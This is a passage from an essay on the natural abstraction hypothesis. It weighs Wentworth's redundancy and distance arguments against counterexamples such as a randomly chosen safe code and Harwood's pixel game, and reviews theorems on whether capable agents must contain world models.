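Zhu and colleagues illustrate their theory with two cameras that photograph a tree. The cameras catch different photons, but both reveal the same position. This is agreement about one property of one object, whereas natural abstractions are supposed to include the concept "tree".

Redundancy does little to narrow down the possible concepts. The light also carries many copies of the position of every leaf and every visible crack in the bark, so a fact can be highly redundant without belonging in a short summary. And "tree" applies to many objects that neither camera has photographed, but a theory about the records of a single object doesn't explain why observers would group those objects together. Two botanists can agree on the position of every twig of a hazel and still disagree about whether it is a tree or a shrub.

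## Do acting agents need only what reaches them from afar?

Two cameras can record the same location for a tree without using that information. But people and animals learn about the world partly to act in it, so Convergence has to hold for agents as well as onlookers. For an agent, we need to distinguish the information that reaches it, the information it stores and the information it needs to act well.

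By the data processing inequality, an agent that learns about the world only through its senses cannot store more information about it than its senses received. But the first six steps of the argument don't limit what the agent needs, and a fact that can't reach its senses can be just as useful to it as one that does.

Suppose a safe opens with a six-digit code that its late owner chose at random and told nobody. There are a million possible codes, so the code holds about 20 bits of information, stored only in a memory chip in the lock. The code does not affect the safe's weight, colour or temperature. Someone who examined everything in the building except the chip would still find all million codes equally likely. The code therefore fails the redundancy test almost completely, because redrawing it once, given everything around it, replaces it with a random number. Yet an heir who wants to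 open the lock needs these 20 bits. Without the code, trying a new one every five seconds would take about 29 days on average.

The safe's mass is the opposite case. A scale, the strain on a crane and the dents in the carpet all give an estimate of it. A removal firm would want to know the mass, but it doesn't help the heir.

The number of bits is a poor guide to usefulness even for the code itself. The first three of its six digits contain half the information, but knowing them raises the chance of opening the safe on the first try only from one in a million to one in 1,000, while knowing all six makes it certain.

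A defender of natural abstractions can answer that concepts are general and this code is a particular fact. Thousands of safes each open with some six-digit number, so "code" may well be a natural abstraction even though no individual code is. That is a good answer for the word "code", but everyone who wants to open this safe will still look for the same number because no other number opens it, so agents can agree on what they need for reasons unrelated to distance or noise.

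### Predicting and intervening

Wentworth allowed for action early on, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, which gives one definition of a summary for prediction and another for planning. He illustrates planning with a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The details of the route around San Francisco affect the plan for Los Angeles only through the choice of highway between the two cities and the rough arrival time.

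For prediction, a summary f(X) of some nearby variables X must keep everything that observing X reveals about distant variables Y. For planning, what matters is the effect of setting X to a chosen value, written do(X = x). The summary then has to satisfy

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′)) whenever f(x) = f(x′).

This must also hold for anything the planner might change far away, such as the route within Los Angeles.

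The two definitions can give different summaries. An observer can learn about a toaster across the room from a thermometer's reading, so a predictive summary of the thermometer has to include the reading. But warming the thermometer by hand does not heat the toaster, so someone planning to change the toaster's temperature can ignore the reading. Wentworth also suggests a combined definition that requires a summary to work for both prediction and action.

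All these definitions average over the other variables nearby. Wentworth noticed this was a choice, because the importance of one variable can depend on the value of another. For example, a program may use one variable to decide which of two others to return. He chose to average because that fitted his examples, such as the astronomer's distant stars.

The safe example shows that averaging can leave out information an agent needs. Suppose someone enters a number into the lock, and we want to predict whether the safe's contents will be in a bank across town next week. Averaged over all the codes the lock might have, every entry has the same one-in-a-million chance of success, so a summary of the entry can omit its digits. If we average over entries instead, a summary of the code can omit its digits for the same reason. It works better to treat the entry and the code as a single chunk, because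 distant things then depend on one bit, which is whether the two match. But an agent who wants to set that bit reliably has to know all 20 bits of the code.

### When goals lie far away

Wentworth's best reply, from his AXRP interview, is that in a reasonably large world nearly everything is far away from any given agent, so most of the goals an agent could have are mainly about distant things. The agent can influence those things only through whatever carries across the distance. The same few quantities should therefore keep turning up when we average over many goals.

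The reply also requires noise. A goal picked at random from all functions of the world's exact state would depend on every atom, so counting goals does not by itself favour short summaries. But if Loss holds, nobody can predict or control those details, so what an agent should do depends only on the part of its goal that involves quantities it can affect from where it is.

Wentworth also builds this idea into his account of what an agent is, proposing that agents optimise things many layers away from themselves. Someone planning a party next month acts today, and the effects have to pass through every day in between. Air molecules bump into the planner's hair all the while, but hardly any of these collisions affect the party, so Wentworth does not count them as actions or observations.

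This argument is convincing about ends but much weaker about means. Wentworth has proved that optimisation, measured by how far an agent narrows down the outcomes, can only fall with distance. If a marble was equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and someone shakes the box so that it must be in one of four, they have applied two bits of optimisation.

Entering one particular number on the safe's keypad, instead of a random one, takes 20 bits. If the number is right, the door is certain to open, whereas a random entry would open it one time in a million, so all 20 bits carry over to the door. If the number is wrong, the door stays shut, as it almost certainly would have anyway, and only about a millionth of a bit carries over. Therefore, to cause a distant event this unlikely, an agent must control something nearby at least as precisely. Choosing the right number for the safe requires knowing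 its combination, and that information never leaves the lock.

Agents with distant goals may therefore have similar interests and still need more than the propagating quantities to act on them. The heir and a thief both care whether the door is open and where the contents go, which are large, visible facts. To affect either, they need to know a small, hidden fact. The same is true of keys and passwords, and of the molecules on a cell that a virus must fit to enter.

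### Narrow goals and new instruments

Some agents have a narrow range of nearby goals. In the interview, Wentworth describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. Sensor molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a steady rate, which lets the cell track whether the concentration is rising. The bacterium keeps swimming if it is, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Sugar concentration is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but the bacterium manages without nearly all the others.

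An agent might also care about the position of one molecule in a box of gas. A critic suggested to Wentworth that pressure would be no use to such an agent. Wentworth answered that someone predicting the position a good while ahead with ordinary instruments still cannot do better than the usual quantities, such as pressure, temperature and volume. Volume is enough here, since the molecule is about equally likely to be anywhere in the box whatever the pressure. Someone who cared about its velocity would need the average energy instead, as in Soares's example. Both goals need only quantities from the usual list. But if the agent cares where the molecule will be just before its next collision, a precise measurement of its motion now is better than anything on the list.

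The critic concluded that natural abstractions depend on what the observer can measure, as Shalizi and Moore argue for macrostates. Wentworth agreed, adding that some goals reward general intelligence and that a generally intelligent agent can pick up almost any natural abstraction when it needs to. The critic thought this plausible, since an agent with poor senses can build better ones, but wanted a more quantitative argument that different starting points lead to similar results.

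Instruments make observers more alike, but they also complicate the argument. Suppose someone had pointed a thermal camera at the keypad just after the owner last used it. If the picture showed six different warm keys but not their order, only 720 codes would remain, so the camera would have provided about 10 of the code's 20 bits. Without the camera, that information would soon have been lost as the warmth spread through the keypad and into the room. A biologist can also copy one DNA molecule into about a billion in 30 rounds, so that a fact once available in only one place can be found in any of the copies.

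None of this conflicts with Screening, since the information still travels from layer to layer. But which information survives now depends on what agents chose to amplify, usually with some goal in mind, so it is no longer a fixed feature of the environment.

### A game on 36 pixels

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are similar. He begins with two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to develop a concept of blue. He adds that brains matter too, since a tarantula would have no good concept of Bulgaria even if it watched lectures on Bulgarian history and won the country's presidency.

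In Harwood's clearest example, two systems with different goals play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels that start in a random pattern. Both systems can see the whole grid, move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. Both must use short programs. System A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for every black pixel in the middle four-by-four square and every white pixel around the rim. Harwood expects A to develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B to develop "middle" and "rim".

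Knowing which half a pixel is in gives zero bits of information about whether it is in the middle square, because the middle square contains eight of the 18 pixels in each half. If A finishes with a perfect score, B scores 18 out of 36 on the same grid, the average for a random pattern.

Harwood concludes that two systems will share concepts only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. He warns that if the hypothesis includes all these conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

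Wentworth replied that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals or constraints would count against the hypothesis, provided the goals reward fairly general abilities and the systems acquire them. A very capable agent would need to be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, while a weaker one would use a subset that depended on its senses and goals. An agent could reason without these abstractions, but it would need an enormous amount of computing power or data.

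The pixel game doesn't meet Wentworth's conditions, because each system has one fixed goal. It is also a poor place to look for natural abstractions as he defines them, because the starting pattern is random and the pixels share no information. Another reader suggested putting both systems on the same grid. A would then have to predict which pixels B was about to flip, so it would have a reason to learn about the middle and the rim. Even without an opponent, a system that knew each pixel's row and column could work out either pair of categories when it needed them.

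So Harwood has a counterexample to the claim that agents' concepts are simply the natural abstractions around them, but not to Wentworth's more careful claim about agents with general abilities. The careful claim is harder to test, though, because whenever two agents disagree, someone can say that one of them isn't general enough yet.

Harwood makes a related point about honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. People can learn what the dances mean, which seems to support the hypothesis, but Harwood objects to calling this natural convergence because they learned it by deliberately studying bees for years. It still counts on Wentworth's account, which requires only that people can acquire the concept when they want it.

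He gives a similar answer about whales, which some ancient texts call fish. He thinks "fish" is still the more useful category for someone studying the shape of their bodies. Biologists prefer "mammal" because it helps with a much wider range of questions, including those about genes and metabolism. In his view both categories are natural, and they overlap. People's goals can then influence which category they use, but the theory alone does not predict their choice.

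Harwood reports a suggestion by another researcher, Alex Altair, that would make the dispute more precise. Perhaps small changes in an agent's goals change its concepts only slightly, and a large change in concepts requires vastly different goals. Proving this would first require a way to measure how much two goals differ and how much two sets of concepts differ. Harwood had not found any work of this kind.

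The agreement among current AI models does little to settle whether the world has preferred summaries, because these models learn from photographs, text and code that people produced, mostly about things of roughly human size. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that collect it and chose where to point them. A learner with data from a very different scale might arrive at different concepts, just as physicists use different theories for atoms and for oceans. The world may still have preferred summaries, but the models' similar data could also explain their agreement, as Harwood's argument would lead us to expect.

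### What capable agents have to know

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says this may be the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. The paper's theorem shows only that at least one of the best possible regulators responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that regulator may simply do the same thing in every state.

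In Wentworth's own version, an agent receives some data, stores a summary of it, and only later learns which of many games it has to play. If the games are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows the best possible play in all of them contains the probability of each possible state of the system, given the data. This is the formal basis for his claim that general goals lead to shared concepts. But an agent that has to prepare for such varied games must keep everything the data reveal about the system. Its summary will be short only if the data reveal little, and records such as photographs and fossils reveal a great deal.

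*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a stronger result about causes. It considers an agent whose decision, such as a diagnosis, affects its score but not the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by giving the patients a new treatment, and tells the agent about the change. If the agent makes the best decision after every change of a certain kind, its decisions determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its score, along with their probabilities.

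The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose it has to say whether a patient is ill, and we want to know how likely illness is after the treatment. Call this probability q. We tell the agent that with probability p somebody has made the patient ill, and that otherwise the patient has had the treatment. The best answer changes from "healthy" to "ill" when

p + (1 − p)q = 1/2.

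If the agent switches at p = 0.375, then q must be 0.2. The agent never stated this probability, but its decisions reveal it.

The theorem has exceptions for finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of possible scores but not their average. It holds approximately for agents whose decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, although weak causal links may then be impossible to recover. Its main limitation is that it requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

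When an agent is guessing a safe's code, the theorem applies to the code but not to the safe's mass, since only the code affects the score. The theorem requires the agent to know how the code determines success and how likely different codes are, but not which code this safe has. It is about what an agent needs for its goal, regardless of how many places that information can be found.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the probability that a certain action in one state leads to another, the agent's behaviour determines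 P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To extract P, we let the agent choose between two goals for many tries of the same action: at most k successes, or more than k. We can infer how likely it takes success to be from the value of k at which it switches goals. With n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, we can estimate a probability of one half to within 2.4 percentage points. Even if an agent is only guaranteed to reach a tenth of the best possible success rate, we can estimate that probability to within 2.3 points, provided the agent can handle about 10,000 sub-goals. But for an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the error for the first agent can be larger than the probability, so that agent may treat the event as impossible.

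Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent caring only about the next state reveals nothing about these probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action. This supports Wentworth's point that goals far ahead in time, unlike immediate ones, force an agent to know how its environment works.

The theorem gives less support to the idea of short summaries. The model it extracts covers every state in a list drawn up beforehand. Two agents that satisfy the conditions will agree because both their models are accurate, without either having found a shorter description. The theorem also doesn't determine how an agent stores what it knows. As Wentworth pointed out on the AXRP podcast, a system could behave perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. He therefore expects shared internal structure to come from a need for robustness as well as from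 good performance.

### Models that keep only what affects reward

An agent with fewer goals can manage with much less information. *Value-equivalent* models, used in reinforcement learning, only have to predict rewards correctly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. For example, the model in MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards, good moves and the likely outcome of a game without having to reconstruct the board or the screen.

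Suppose an action can lead to any of 1,000 states, and a goal assigns a value v(s) to each state s. A model with probabilities Q(s) is value-equivalent to the real environment, with probabilities P(s), if

Σₛ Q(s)v(s) = Σₛ P(s)v(s).

The real environment has 1,000 probabilities, but only 999 are independent because they must add up to one. A single goal fixes one weighted average of them and leaves 998 numbers free. It takes 999 sufficiently different goals to force the model to match the environment completely.

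This gives us a precise version of Wentworth's argument about averaging. If every goal depends only on whether the safe's door ends up open, the model needs only one probability, however many goals there are. If the goals also depend on finer details, each new kind of detail adds to what the model must contain. Averaging over goals therefore produces a short summary only if the goals depend on a few quantities. Wentworth expects this because of distance and noise, but these reasons are weaker for agents that act on things nearby.

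*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to proving Convergence for agents. Its theorems cover agents that see only part of their environment, sometimes act at random, and do well on average rather than on every task. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in a similar direction.) In Nayebi's set-up, agents bet on what they will observe after certain actions.

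Suppose the sky looks the same on two mornings, but the chance of rain is 90 per cent if the previous day's wind came from the south and 10 per cent if it came from the north. An agent that remembers only the sky has to bet the same way on both mornings. On average it wins half its bets, which is 44 per cent fewer than the 90 per cent won by an agent that remembers the wind. An agent that does much better than half must store some information about the wind.

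Nayebi then considers two agents that make almost no avoidable errors on the same bets, and whose memories keep only the distinctions those bets require. The agents must divide up their past experience in exactly the same way, although they may label the divisions differently. This convergence theorem makes no assumption about how the agents work inside. It does assume that both face the same bets, which is close to Harwood's condition that they have similar goals.

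The theorem does not imply that an agent must make distinctions that are irrelevant to its goals. Systems A and B could both play the pixel game perfectly with the smallest possible memories and still have no categories in common. A locksmith opening a safe has to tell one code from another, and a removal firm has to know the safe's weight, but neither needs the other's information.
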